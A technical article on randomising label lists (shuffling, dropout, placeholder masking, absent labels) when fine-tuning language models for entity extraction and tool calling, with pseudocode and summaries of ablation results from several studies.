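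That conclusion is reasonable for a model that will only ever use one label set. Each model was trained on a single dataset, so the text and the examples were enough to determine the labels, as the text is for *Dispatch*. The models had never seen an instruction in training, so the test measured how much an unfamiliar passage disrupted them. It could not show whether training with an instruction teaches a model to read it. A vocabulary count would not have helped either, because the software allowed the models to write only the dataset's own labels.

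### Whether current models still fall back on habit

Recent instruction-tuned models still strongly favour certain answer formats. In *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, Lim and Lim (2026) tested 20 of them, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on the same multiple-choice questions with the options labelled by letters, Arabic numerals or Roman numerals. The prompt asked for the label alone. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, 98.8 per cent of outputs were permitted labels when the labels were Arabic numerals, compared with 51.2 per cent for letters and 44.1 per cent for Roman numerals.

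Many of the failures came from models using Arabic numerals when told to use letters or Roman numerals. When Lim and Lim also accepted Arabic numerals in those two conditions, the number of models with more than 80 per cent acceptable outputs rose from 7 to 13. Adding three worked examples to the prompt did not improve results by a statistically significant amount. Removing the instruction lowered MMLU accuracy by an average of 1.9 points with Arabic numerals and 10.8 points with Roman numerals, so the instruction helped most with the labels that the models were least likely to use.

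Instruction tuning on a fixed template may not be the cause of this habit. Lim and Lim compared five tuned models with their untuned versions on two kinds of prompt. Tuning raised average accuracy in nine of the ten comparisons but narrowed the gap between label styles in only five, which suggests that the preference partly existed before tuning. Their strict scoring may also exaggerate the problem, since the scoring method can change how sensitive a model appears to be. Two Phi-3 models produced almost no acceptable outputs with letters, even when numerals were counted as acceptable. They seem more likely to have added text around the label than to have been unable to write "A".

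Other studies connect the habits more directly to fine-tuning. *InstructReplay* (2026) fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models on question–answer pairs whose answers averaged about 30 tokens, while the models' usual replies to general instructions averaged about 340. When one model was then asked for a letter to a friend entirely in lowercase, it replied with a single sentence and used capitals. Knowledge suffered far less when the researchers measured it by the probability of each answer option, so a test that required no writing would have missed most of the damage.

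Gan and colleagues trained small add-on modules for several models, each on the same content in one of four answer formats, such as plain text or a field in a structured data file. They then tested each module in all four formats. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, training in one format raised accuracy by 41 to 46 points in that format and by almost nothing in the others. Only 2 to 7 of the 24 combinations of task and training format showed this pattern, depending on the model and training run. Scoring the answers under the training format as well would show whether a model had ignored the requested format or could no longer do the task in it.

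The dependence on familiar forms extends beyond formats that a prompt specifies. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) banned a single punctuation mark or common word and found that the answers of seven tuned models became 14 to 48 per cent less comprehensive. Untuned models showed no systematic decline under the same bans, which is good evidence that tuning had made the models' competence depend on particular ways of writing.

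To see whether a model will set aside a familiar task when the prompt asks it to, a tester can give an instruction that contradicts the usual one. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) is a benchmark made up of such instructions. Some of its prompts revise an instruction partway through, and others ask for answers based only on a text that contradicts known facts. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, turned the idea into an old-meaning score. They asked Qwen3.5 models to choose a wrong option, report the opposite sentiment or double the answer to a sum, but marked the results against the original answers. Their failure rate counts only the questions that a model gets right under the normal instruction:

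failure rate = P(original answer under the changed instruction | correct answer under the normal instruction)

Restricting the count in this way prevents a model from appearing to follow the instruction merely because it can't do the task. On a reading-comprehension test with four options, the failure rate was 95.7 per cent for the 0.8-billion-parameter model, 98.0 for 2 billion, 80.7 for 4 billion, 25.1 for 9 billion and 4.2 for 27 billion. Picking options at random would give a rate of about 25 per cent, so the 9-billion-parameter result is ambiguous. The 27-billion-parameter model's rate is well below chance, which means it usually identified the correct option and avoided it as instructed.

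The trend was uneven. On one arithmetic dataset, the rate rose from 5.2 per cent at 9 billion parameters to 17.7 per cent at 27 billion. On sentences from financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model's rate averaged 57.3 per cent across three wordings of the same request, with a standard deviation of 47.5 points, so its compliance depended heavily on the wording. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning mode and asked for the answer immediately, so some smaller models may have understood the request but been unable to find the right answer and change it in one step.

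## How to randomise a label list in training data

A developer can randomise label lists while turning annotated examples into prompts, without changing the model or the loss. The main difficulty is keeping the prompt and answer consistent, because some changes to the list also change the correct answer.

### The procedure

For each training example, the code splits the dataset's labels into those the annotators used in that example (present) and the rest (absent). It lists the present labels with a selection of absent ones, drops some labels at random, shuffles the remainder and, if required, replaces the label names with placeholders. It then writes the answer from the original annotations, leaving out entities whose labels were dropped and using any placeholders in place of the original names.

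```
function make_example(text, entities, all_labels):
    present = labels used in entities
    listed = []
    for label in all_labels:
        if label not in present and random() > keep_absent:
            skip                        # dynamic label set
        else if random() < drop:
            skip                        # label dropout
        else:
            add label to listed
    shuffle(listed)                     # label shuffling
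    for position, label in listed:
        name[label] = "LABEL_" + position if masking, else label
    prompt = template(text, name and description of each listed label)
    answer = name and text of each entity whose label is in listed
    return prompt, answer (or "none" if it is empty)
```

Setting `keep_absent` to 1 turns off the dynamic label set, and setting `drop` to 0 turns off dropout.

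The code has to shuffle the labels after selecting them. If it listed the present labels first and appended the absent ones, the model could tell from a label's position whether the text contained it. The pseudocode for *IEPile* (Gui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), a collection of information-extraction prompts, also combines the two groups before shuffling. Placeholder numbers have to follow the shuffled order too. If they followed the dataset's original order, LABEL_3 would mean "organisation" in every example, and the model could memorise that code as easily as the label's name.

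The function should run every time an example comes up in training. Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2023), in *GoLLIE*, trained their extraction model for three epochs, or passes through the data, and Yang and colleagues trained theirs for five. Fresh draws would give each sentence a different list in each epoch. If a sentence's list never changes, the sentence again predicts the list, and the model can memorise the sentence and its answer together.

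Randomisation is also a reason to compute the loss only on the answer. Sainz and colleagues found that shuffling, dropping and masking made the label definitions in the prompt impossible to predict, so the loss on those tokens was much higher than the loss on the answer. Excluding the prompt from the loss made training faster and improved the results.

### One sentence, four operations

Suppose *Dispatch* has ten entity types instead of three. The sentence "Rosa Marin flew from Oslo to Lima" contains two of them, person and location. Each row of the table applies one more operation to the result of the row above. The rest of the prompt stays the same.

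| Operation | Label list in the prompt | Correct answer | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | person, location, organisation, date, event, product, vehicle, disease, law, language | person: Rosa Marin; location: Oslo; location: Lima | – |
| Label shuffling | law, vehicle, person, date, disease, location, event, language, organisation, product | person: Rosa Marin; location: Oslo; location: Lima | Answer-preserving |
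| Dynamic label set | vehicle, person, date, disease, location, organisation | person: Rosa Marin; location: Oslo; location: Lima | Answer-preserving |
| Label dropout | vehicle, date, location, organisation | location: Oslo; location: Lima | Answer-changing |
| Name masking | LABEL_1 (a machine that carries people or goods), LABEL_2 (a day, month or year), LABEL_3 (a place, such as a city or mountain), LABEL_4 (a company, institution or similar body) | LABEL_3: Oslo; LABEL_3: Lima | Answer-changing |

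The procedure in the table shuffles the labels before deleting some, while the pseudocode shuffles them afterwards. The resulting order is equally random, because deleting labels at random from a shuffled list leaves the others in random order.

In this example, dropout removed "person" and "disease", but only removing "person" changed the answer. Dropout still counts as answer-changing because the code has to check the answer after every draw. Shuffling preserves the answer only because the answer lists entities in the order they appear in the text. If the answer grouped them in the order of the label list, the code would have to reorder it after each shuffle.

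### Why short lists can cause over-extraction

As a side effect, the dynamic label set raises the share of listed labels that are present. In the original list, 2 of the 10 labels are present, a share of one fifth. If the code always keeps those two and keeps each of the other eight with probability 0.5, the average list has 2 + 8 × 0.5 = 6 labels, and over many draws a third of the listed labels are present.

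The share of listed labels that are present in the sentence also depends on the length of the list. Both present labels always stay, so they make up 2/n of a list of n labels, which is one fifth of a list of ten but two thirds of a list of three. If a user asks for three of the ten types, chosen without regard to the sentence, the sentence will contain 0.6 of them on average, whereas every three-label list for this sentence in training had two. For a three-label list, the odds that a listed label is present were therefore 2 to 1 in training but are 1 to 4 in use. A model that has learned the training odds will report an entity on much weaker evidence from the text, so it may over-extract when the list is short.

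Dropping each label independently, whether present or absent, avoids this. With a drop rate of 0.15, the average list has 8.5 labels, of which 1.7 are present, so the share is still one fifth. This average share is the same at every list length because all ten labels are equally likely to survive. The model therefore cannot use the length of the list to predict how much to extract. Applying dropout after a dynamic label set does not restore the original share, because dropout removes present and absent labels at the same rate.

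Several studies show that the share of absent labels in the list matters. Gui and colleagues warn that a model trained only on lists of labels present in the text will tend to give an answer for every label it is asked about. *GLiNER* (Zaratiana, Tomeh and colleagues, 2023) found the same tendency in a small entity-recognition model. Training without absent types gave high recall but low precision, and lists with half their types absent worked better than lists with three quarters absent.

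*WhisperNER* (Ayache, Pirchi and colleagues, 2024), a model that transcribes speech and labels entities in one step, performed best when trained with about 66 per cent absent types. That is the same share as in the calculation above, so a list with a third of its labels present is not harmful in itself. The best share probably depends on the lists that users will supply. These comparisons varied the overall share of absent types, so they don't show how much over-extraction comes from list length.

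### Choosing the absent labels

When a dataset has a fixed label set, an example's absent labels are those in the set that it does not use. Pile-NER, the training data for GLiNER, has no fixed set. It has 44,889 passages and about 13,000 entity types, and each passage is labelled only with the types found in it. Zaratiana and colleagues therefore took absent types from other examples in the same training batch and limited each list to 25 types.

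The way absent labels are borrowed can also create a shortcut. *UniversalNER* (2023) compared training without absent types, with absent types drawn at equal probability, and with absent types drawn in proportion to their frequency in the dataset. The last method worked best, probably because drawing at equal probability rarely selects a common type such as "person" as an absent label, even though many texts contain it. The presence of "person" on the list would then strongly suggest that the text mentions someone. Drawing by frequency weakens this association.

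Ayache and colleagues compared three methods in short training runs. Drawing individual types at random gave an F1 of 20.22. Copying all the types from another randomly chosen example gave 25.83, and choosing types similar in meaning to those present gave 25.91. They suggest that copied types work well because they belong together in context. Copying also picks common types more often, which may explain part of the gain. They adopted copying because searching for similar types took extra work and scored only 0.08 points higher.

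Listing similar labels together may be more useful where the boundaries between types are less clear. Gui and colleagues built a dictionary of easily confused labels, such as "layoff" and "dismissal", so that these would appear together more often. Removing the dictionary made little difference to entity recognition but clearly lowered performance on one relation dataset and one event dataset.

The dictionary also reduces the number of prompts. With 48 labels and four per prompt, Gui and colleagues needed about 3 prompts per text instead of 12, because they left out most of the dissimilar absent labels. If 2 of the 48 labels are present in a text, their share of the prompted labels rises from 1 in 24 to about 1 in 6, which may also encourage over-extraction.

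Borrowing labels from other datasets can also make the training answers wrong. Suppose the code adds "geopolitical entity" from *Bulletin* to a *Dispatch* prompt. The annotators of *Dispatch* never used that label, so the code treats it as absent, and the answer implies that Oslo is not a geopolitical entity. The code can safely treat a label as absent only if the annotators looked for it and found nothing. The risk is greatest when a borrowed label resembles one that is present in the example.

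### Drop rates and empty answers

A higher drop rate gives the model more reason to read the list but removes more annotations from the answers. For a drop rate p, each present label contributes this much uncertainty, in bits, about the correct answer:

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The table applies this to the sentence about Rosa Marin, with two present labels out of ten and no other randomisation.

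| Drop rate | Average number of labels listed | Bits that the list supplies about the answer | Share of annotations removed | Share of answers that are empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9.5 | 0.57 | 5% | 0.25% |
| 0.15 | 8.5 | 1.22 | 15% | 2.25% |
| 0.30 | 7 | 1.76 | 30% | 9% |
| 0.50 | 5 | 2.00 | 50% | 25% |

*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) used a rate of 0.15 for a safety classifier. This rate already gives about three fifths of the maximum while removing few annotations. If the code draws a new list each epoch, the removal is temporary, because an entity missing from the answer in one epoch will usually return in the next.

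Examples with empty answers are worth keeping because they teach the model that a list may have no matches in the text. Some data-preparation software discards them, which leaves every list in training with at least one match. Dropout at low rates produces few empty answers, so a developer may want to add texts that contain none of the listed types. Yang and colleagues added up to 80 negative examples per dataset, a fifth of the 400 examples they allowed for each entity type. Writing "none" in the answer also makes an intentionally empty result easy to distinguish from output that was cut off.

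When a classification task has exactly one correct class, label dropout can remove it and leave no right answer in the list. The code should either always keep the correct class or offer "none of these" as an option.

A developer whose label list will never change has little reason to randomise it. Yang and colleagues switched off randomisation in experiments that tested the model on the same datasets it had trained on.

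### When to keep descriptions

A description is essential when a label's name is masked, and useful when an ordinary name is ambiguous. In MultiNERD, one of the datasets Sainz and colleagues used to test their model, "media" covers fictional characters and languages as well as films, books and songs, which a model could hardly infer from the name.

A description can also reveal a masked name. In one example from Sainz and colleagues, the description of the class ProgrammingLanguage begins by saying that it refers to a programming language. Even after masking, a model could rely on the words "programming language" and ignore the detailed rules. The developer can reword such descriptions, but the usual word for a type is often the clearest.

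If label descriptions never change, a model may learn to identify the dataset from them. To make the descriptions harder to memorise, Sainz and colleagues used paraphrased definitions and drew five example entities for each class from a pool of ten. Descriptions also limit how many labels fit into a prompt, so Sainz and colleagues suggest dividing 100 labels among ten prompts and combining the answers.

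### When test lists are longer or shorter than training lists

Randomising which labels appear does not by itself prepare a model for lists of every length. Gui and colleagues trained the language model Baichuan2 on three datasets with 18, 33 and 49 labels, always listing the full set. When they tested it with full lists and with 10 labels per prompt, it performed significantly worse on the shorter lists, although all the labels had appeared in training. The model tended to produce an answer for every label it was asked about.

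The researchers suggest that the number of labels is a key factor in how well a model generalises. But the training lists were also fixed, so the model may have learned to ignore them and still extract all 18 types when asked for 10. A vocabulary count on the shorter lists would help distinguish the two explanations.

To remedy this, they divided each label set into small groups and wrote a separate prompt for each group. They aimed for six labels per prompt in entity recognition and four in relation and event extraction, with some variation. The 54,994 training texts in OntoNotes became 98,233 prompts with three to eight labels each, and 76 per cent of the prompts had exactly six. At test time, the user divides a longer list in the same way.

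This method keeps more annotations than dropout. Suppose the code randomly splits the ten types in *Dispatch* into two lists of five and writes a prompt for each. Every entity then appears in exactly one of the two answers, and on average one fifth of the labels on each list are present. Each list provides about 1.99 bits of information about its answer, almost as much as dropout with a rate of 0.5. However, the model has to process the sentence twice.

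Splitting the label list across prompts also separates labels that can apply to the same entity. If "scientist" is in one prompt and "person" in another, the model may report Marie Curie under both, and the user then needs a rule for choosing one. Gui and colleagues rejected single-label prompts partly because training with several labels in the same prompt should help a model learn to distinguish them.

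A developer can also train on a wide range of list lengths. With ten labels and a fixed drop rate of 0.15, only about 1 per cent of lists have five labels or fewer, so the code can instead draw a new rate for each example, say between 0 and 0.7, and apply it to all ten labels. Lists then vary from one or two labels to ten, and the average share of present labels stays at one fifth at every length. Dropout cannot make a list longer than the original, so a developer who expects lists of 40 labels has to add labels from other datasets or split the lists at test time.

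### Common mistakes and their signs

Most mistakes in the code produce no error message, because the resulting prompts look normal. Printing a few dozen finished examples, including the same example from two different epochs, will expose many of these mistakes.

| Mistake | Sign |
|---|---|
| The answer still names a label that the code removed from the list | The model often answers with unlisted labels |
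| The answer uses numbers or placeholders from before the shuffle | The model finds the right entities but gives them the wrong labels, and the training loss stays high |
| Each placeholder always stands for the same type | The model does well until a tester swaps the placeholders |
| The code draws a list once and reuses it in every epoch | The training loss keeps falling, but the loss on the same texts with new lists does not |
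| Present labels come before absent ones | Moving a label to the front of the list makes the model more likely to use it |
| The software discards empty answers | The model reports something even when no listed type occurs |

An automatic check that every label in an answer is also on the list easily prevents the first mistake. It also matters to check the reverse, that every annotated entity whose label is still listed appears in the answer. Sainz and colleagues removed classes from the prompt and answer together, and found unlisted labels in fewer than 1 per cent of their model's predictions on each new dataset. On MultiNERD, 51 of 67,142 predictions had unlisted labels.

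These checks do not catch problems with "other" classes, whose meaning depends on the rest of the list. Some datasets have a "miscellaneous" class for named entities that fit no other category. Suppose dropout removes "organisation" but keeps "miscellaneous". A company name now fits the definition of "miscellaneous", but the code leaves it out of the expected answer because its original label has gone. To give that answer, the model must rely on having memorised that this dataset normally has a separate label for organisations. Randomisation then rewards the kind of memorisation it was meant to prevent. A typical sign is that scores for "miscellaneous" fall when neighbouring labels are missing.

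The simplest fix is to remove "miscellaneous" whenever the code removes any other label. Alternatively, the code can relabel the removed label's entities as "miscellaneous", which fits the definition but changes what the class contains from one example to the next.

A similar problem arises when a dataset has both "scientist" and "person", and uses "person" only for people who are not scientists. If dropout removes "scientist", the prompt still includes "person" but the answer leaves out Marie Curie. A more exact name is enough to fix this. Yang and colleagues renamed such classes in the style of "person -> others", and a description such as "a person who is not a scientist" has the same effect. Either wording keeps its meaning without the "scientist" label, so the shortened answer remains correct.

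## How much label-list randomisation helps in entity recognition

In the two most detailed ablations, randomising the label list raised F1 on unfamiliar datasets by about one point. Yang and colleagues switched the randomisation off in a model trained on dozens of datasets, and Sainz and colleagues removed each random operation separately. Clearer label definitions and example entities helped several times as much. Both experiments may understate the benefit of randomisation, because other parts of the training probably had some of the same effect and the test prompts kept ordinary label names.

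### Forty training datasets and fourteen held out

Yang and colleagues divided their 54 datasets into 40 for training and 14 for testing. The training datasets cover 341 entity types, 119 in English and 222 in Chinese. The English test sets consist of film queries, restaurant queries and texts on artificial intelligence, literature, music, politics and science. The Chinese ones include legal case descriptions, addresses, mathematics books and social media posts. The 14 test sets contain 20,723 examples in total.

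The researchers used a dynamic label set and label dropout to stop models from memorising fixed label lists. Without these measures, every prompt built from Taobao, a dataset of Chinese product titles, would have had product name and brand as its labels.

Their method had two other main components. Annotators standardised the definitions by renaming entity types whose meanings differed between datasets, such as "location". A pruning step then kept up to 400 varied examples of each entity type in each dataset, which cut the training data from 1,419,161 examples to 51,907. The table shows how removing these components affected the scores of a 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 model, averaged over four runs.

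| Training method | English F1 | Chinese F1 | Average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 69.8 | 60.3 | 65.1 | – |
| Without dynamic label set and label dropout | 68.5 | 59.7 | 64.1 | −1.0 |
| Without data pruning | 66.2 | 56.6 | 61.4 | −3.7 |
| Without standardised definitions | 62.4 | 58.5 | 60.5 | −4.6 |
| Dataset names in place of standardised definitions | 60.5 | 57.0 | 58.8 | −6.3 |
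| Without randomisation, pruning or standardisation | 50.3 | 52.5 | 51.4 | −13.7 |

Removing the randomisation lowered the score by 1.3 points in English and 0.6 in Chinese. The researchers removed the dynamic label set and the dropout together, so the result does not show which of them helped. They also do not report how much the scores vary between runs, which matters when the differences are this small.

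Other changes to the same system had larger effects. Increasing the model size from 7 to 20 billion parameters raised the English score by 2.3 points and the Chinese score by 2.0. Adding written annotation guidelines to the prompts raised a Chinese-only model's score from 57.9 to 62.3.

Without standardisation the score fell by 4.6 points, and putting dataset names in the prompts lowered it by a further 1.7, a larger drop than removing the randomisation caused.

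### Why the gain was small

One likely reason is that the models already used their label lists fairly well. Every label in the film and restaurant test sets was new to them, and strict F1 gives no credit for giving the right entity an old label, so a model that ignored the list would have scored close to zero. The baseline, which had no randomisation, pruning or standardisation, scored 49.7 on films and 36.6 on restaurants. By contrast, models fine-tuned on a single frozen Sokoban prompt solved no puzzles once the actions had new names. Training on 40 datasets with different lists apparently teaches a model to make some use of them.

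The other components may also have made randomisation less necessary. Pruning cut MultiNERD, a dataset of Wikipedia text with 16 entity types, from 130,623 training examples to 4,659, so its label list appeared far less often in training. Standardisation gave conflicting types different names, which made it less useful for the model to identify which dataset a prompt came from.

The scores suggest that the components overlap. Removing them one at a time lowered the score by 4.6, 3.7 and 1.0 points, a total of 9.3, but removing all three lowered it by 13.7. The 4.4-point difference presumably arises because, when only one component is removed, the others make up for it. If the components only overlap and never strengthen one another, adding randomisation alone to the baseline would raise the score by between 1.0 and 5.4 points. The ablation doesn't include a model with only randomisation added,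 so the gain could be anywhere in that range.

F1 is also an imperfect measure of whether a model uses the label list in its prompt. Yang and colleagues examined their best model's errors on restaurant queries and found reasonable answers that broke the dataset's conventions, which a model can't learn through randomisation if the prompt doesn't state them. For example, the dataset labels the whole phrase "open right now" in "any restaurants open right now" as operating hours.

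Sainz and colleagues found a more extreme case in MultiNERD, where the written definition of "time" includes years but the annotators did not label them. Their model followed the definition, labelled years, and scored an F1 of 3.5 on that type.

### Removing one operation at a time

The GoLLIE model of Sainz and colleagues takes its label list as Python code. Each label is a class, with a written definition and a few example entities in the comments. The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter Code-LLaMA on nine datasets, mostly of news and biomedical text. Some of these datasets conflict. For instance, pronouns count as persons in ACE05 but not in CoNLL.

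They then tested the model zero-shot, meaning without training on the test datasets. The average covers 17 test scores, 13 for entity recognition and 4 for finding events and their participants. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the removal had no effect.

| Removed from training | Type of component | F1 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 55.3 | – |
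| Label shuffling | Answer-preserving randomisation | 55.9 | 0.072 |
| Paraphrased definitions | Answer-preserving randomisation | 54.8 | 0.11 |
| Name masking | Answer-changing randomisation | 54.6 | 0.10 |
| Label dropout | Answer-changing randomisation | 54.0 | 0.004 |
| Example entities | Information about the label | 49.9 | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| All of the above and the definitions | – | 42.3 | 5.1 × 10⁻¹³ |

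Label dropout was the only randomisation with a statistically significant effect, and removing it lowered the score by 1.3 points. The effect remains significant after multiplying the p-value by five, to 0.02, to correct for the five components removed one at a time. For comparison, the 34-billion-parameter GoLLIE scored 1.9 points higher than the 7-billion-parameter one.

Removing the example entities lowered the score by 5.4 points, about four times as much as removing dropout did. These examples show the model what a label covers, so the decrease is probably due more to lost information than to lost randomness. Removing everything lowered the score by 13.0 points, but that baseline also lacked the written definitions, so unlike the corresponding baseline for B2NER, it cannot show how much the effects of the randomisations overlap.

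None of this would have been visible on the training datasets, where the full model averaged 73.0 and the baseline 73.3. The extra noise did little harm to performance there, and the baseline could perform well without using the definitions because it had learned each dataset's conventions from the annotations.

Sainz and colleagues attribute the weak effects of shuffling, paraphrasing and masking to computing the loss only on the answer, which they think already limits how far a model can overfit to the definitions. This is plausible for paraphrasing, which is meant to stop a model from memorising the wording. It is less convincing for masking, because a model trained this way can still ignore the list or use it as a tag. The researchers could have tested their explanation by repeating the ablation with the loss computed on the whole prompt.

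### Why masking does not clearly fit the theory

The results for dropout and shuffling fit the information argument. Dropout, which changes the answer, had a measurable benefit. Shuffling does not change the answer, and the model did slightly better without it, though that difference could easily be chance.

Removing masking from GoLLIE lowered its score by only 0.7 points, with a p-value of 0.10. Masking should have helped at least as much as dropout, since it can make the answer depend even more on the label list.

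Noise alone could explain this. The scores without masking varied by 0.6 points between runs, three times as much as those without dropout. A rough calculation from the p-value puts the 90 per cent interval for the benefit of masking at about −0.2 to 1.6 points. That range includes the 1.3-point benefit of dropout, so the ablation does not show that dropout works better than masking.

The test may also have been unable to show what masking taught. Masking trains a model to rely on a label's description when its name is useless, but every test prompt used real label names, such as "song" or "politician", which a language model already understands from pre-training. Training with random action words had a very large effect in Sokoban, where the prompts did give the actions arbitrary new names.

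A more direct test would replace the label names in GoLLIE's test prompts with placeholders, or swap the definitions of "song" and "band". After that swap, the model would exchange the two labels in its answers only if it relied on the definitions rather than the names.

Dropout and masking may also substitute for each other. Both penalise a model for answering from memory, and the researchers only reported results for removing one at a time. The B2NER ablation avoids this problem because it removed all the list randomisation at once, but its prompts never used masking.

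Masked examples also give the model no practice in connecting a label's name with its definition, although users will normally supply both. This may have reduced the benefit of masking.

### Signs of old label habits

Sainz and colleagues also compared labels that resembled a training label with labels that were entirely new. They defined "new" strictly, so "country" counted as seen because the training data included "geopolitical entity". GoLLIE averaged 54.6 on seen labels and 47.5 on new ones, while the baseline averaged 41.2 and 31.6. The gap was therefore 7.1 points for GoLLIE and 9.6 for the baseline, which suggests that GoLLIE depends less on familiar labels.

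However, these averages cover different datasets, because two datasets have no new labels and another two have no seen labels. The next table averages the published scores over only the 11 test sets that have both kinds.

| Model | Seen labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 7 billion parameters | 39.8 | 32.2 |
| GoLLIE, 7 billion | 54.7 | 47.4 |
| GoLLIE, 13 billion | 54.0 | 47.3 |
| GoLLIE, 34 billion | 54.6 | 51.2 |

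In this comparison, definitions and randomisation together improved scores on seen and new labels by about 15 points each. The gap between seen and new labels hardly changed at 7 billion parameters and narrowed clearly only in the largest model.

The remaining gap comes mostly from one test set. On WikiEvents entities, the 7-billion-parameter GoLLIE scored 81.5 on seen labels and 0 on new ones, which include "body part" and "side of conflict". Without that test set, its averages are 52.0 for seen labels and 52.1 for new ones.

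In 8 of the 11 test sets, GoLLIE did better on new labels than on those seen in training. Sainz and colleagues explain that a familiar label can have a very different definition in a new dataset, so what the model has learned about it can lead to errors. Some seen labels are also vague, such as "miscellaneous", on which GoLLIE scored 5.2 in the artificial intelligence dataset. The comparison therefore reflects the difficulty of the labels as well as their familiarity, and a small gap is poor evidence that a model has stopped relying on memorised labels.

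GoLLIE often labelled political parties as organisations, even though the label list included "political party" with its own definition. None of the training datasets had that label, and the news datasets among them put parties under "organisation". GoLLIE scored 34.9 on political parties, compared with 11.2 for the baseline, so it had only partly lost this tendency.

GoLLIE made a similar mistake with scientists, labelling them "person" even though the list defined "person" as someone who is not a scientist. Its F1 on "scientist" was only 5.8. Its answers almost always used permitted labels, so checking only whether the labels were permitted would have missed both problems.

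These errors do not prove that the model ignored the list. A party is an organisation and a scientist is a person, so a model that understood the labels might still prefer the broader ones. A tester could check this by removing "organisation" from the list. If the model then labelled the parties correctly, it had already understood "political party". If it left them out, it had probably not connected that label with the parties in the text.

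GoLLIE overcame the same kind of habit on "writer", where its F1 was 65.1 against the baseline's 4.2, although that label was also new and competed with "person". The baseline lacked both definitions and randomisation, so the comparison cannot show which of them made the difference. For political parties, the researchers recommend training on more datasets, and more varied ones.

### When label order gives away the answer

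Shuffling made no useful difference to GoLLIE, but leaving it out can ruin a model if the order of the list depends on the answer. *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (Graehl, 2026) adapted the extraction model GLiNER2 to find personal information in 35 languages. Each training prompt listed the entity types present in the passage and eight absent ones. In the first attempt, the present types always came first, and this pattern remained during training because the software leaves shuffling off by default.

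Graehl then trained a second model from the same starting point and on the same data, but with the entity types listed in random order. The table shows F1 on 1,283 passages annotated by people and 659 annotated by language models. A stretch of text counts as correct if its boundaries match the annotation exactly, whatever type the model gives it.

| Training updates | Human-annotated, unshuffled | Human-annotated, shuffled | Model-annotated, unshuffled | Model-annotated, shuffled |
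|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.4 | 57.4 | 50.1 | 50.1 |
| 600 | 67.2 | 63.3 | 55.4 | 58.8 |
| 1,000 | 60.7 | 60.9 | 50.4 | 58.0 |
| 2,000 | 41.2 | 60.3 | 33.9 | 58.6 |

Late in training, the unshuffled model favoured whichever types came first in the test prompt. For example, it labelled place names as administrative areas because that type was at the top of the list. By 2,000 updates, it performed worse than before adaptation.

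The result is compatible with GoLLIE's. In Graehl's first attempt, the labels' positions in the list revealed which of them occurred in the text. Shuffling removed that leak, which is a different benefit from forcing a model to read what the labels mean. There is no such leak when a dataset's labels always appear in the same order.

Shuffling the label list mainly made longer training safe, and stopping early would also have prevented most of the damage. Graehl selected the unshuffled model after 600 updates and the shuffled one after 2,500, then set a confidence threshold for each. The shuffled model was 2.6 points better at finding what to redact on all the model-annotated text. It was 1.5 points worse on the human-annotated text, but that difference could be chance, and Graehl had also used those passages to help select the unshuffled model. Neither model was reliably better on the two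 collections combined.

### Dropout and absent labels in other models

A few studies of other extraction models measure the effect of label dropout on its own. Zaratiana and colleagues found that randomly dropping entity types in GLiNER, the predecessor of GLiNER2, raised out-of-domain F1 by just over 1.4 points on average. This is close to the 1.3 points for GoLLIE, but the mechanism may differ.

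GLiNER scores each pairing of a text span with a listed type separately, so it cannot produce a label missing from the list. Dropping "person" from the list removes its scores and leaves the correct scores for "location" unchanged. Zaratiana and colleagues dropped types to prepare the model for different numbers of them. Dropout also varies the length of GoLLIE's lists, which could explain some of its gain from dropout.

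Ayache and colleagues measured a more direct effect in their speech model, WhisperNER. The model writes its labels as text, so it can produce a label that the prompt did not list. Training with dropout made this less common. The team also shuffled the labels but did not test shuffling separately.

Label dropout does not always help. *GLiREL* (2025) tested it in relation extraction, where a model must identify how two entities are connected. Randomly dropping relation labels improved results on the Wiki-ZSL dataset but lowered them on FewRel. The paper suggests that Wiki-ZSL, which has more entity pairs and relation labels, requires more generalisation. Each FewRel example has only one entity pair, so dropout may have added noise.

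Adding absent labels to the list has had a much larger effect than dropout. Zaratiana and colleagues tried three proportions in GLiNER:

| Share of listed types absent from the text | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 49.3 | 58.1 | 53.3 |
| 50% | 62.3 | 59.7 | 60.9 |
| 75% | 61.1 | 56.5 | 58.6 |

Raising the share of absent types from zero to half increased F1 by 7.6 points, almost entirely through better precision. In *UniversalNER*, choosing absent types by their frequency gave results 21.9 per cent better than using none, and 5.7 per cent better than drawing them with equal probability.

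These gains come from correcting a different fault, which is that GLiNER's training data, Pile-NER, labels each passage only with the entity types found in it. Unless absent types are added, every listed label has a match in the text, and a model learns to find a match even when there is none. Datasets with a fixed label list, such as CoNLL, already include absent labels in most prompts, so a developer who trains on them should not expect a gain of this size from varying the list.

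## Replacing label and tool names with arbitrary ones

Training with arbitrary names helps most when the names a model is later given are new, meaningless or misleading. GoLLIE's tests used ordinary names, so they did not cover those cases. In classification with unfamiliar labels, such training has raised accuracy by 9 to 16 points. But it can reduce performance when the names are informative, especially in small models.

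### How a familiar name makes the description redundant

In tool calling, a language model receives a list of functions that a computer can run and writes a call to the one that fits the user's request. In the first prompt below, the functions have ordinary names.

```
Functions:
  get_forecast(city, day): predicts the weather. city = a place; day = a weekday
  get_traffic(city, day): predicts road delays. city = a place; day = a weekday
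Request: Will it rain in Oslo on Friday?
Answer: get_forecast(city="Oslo", day="Friday")
```

The second has arbitrary names, in the function list and in the answer.

```
Functions:
  qv3(h8, t1): predicts road delays. h8 = a place; t1 = a weekday
  zk7(m4, b9): predicts the weather. m4 = a place; b9 = a weekday
Request: Will it rain in Oslo on Friday?
Answer: zk7(m4="Oslo", b9="Friday")
```

In the first prompt, a model can choose `get_forecast` because it learned the word "forecast" in pre-training or saw the tool's name in other training examples. Either way, the description adds almost nothing, so training does little to make the model use it. In the second prompt, the names don't help, and if the order of the list is also random, a model that ignores the descriptions can do no better than chance.

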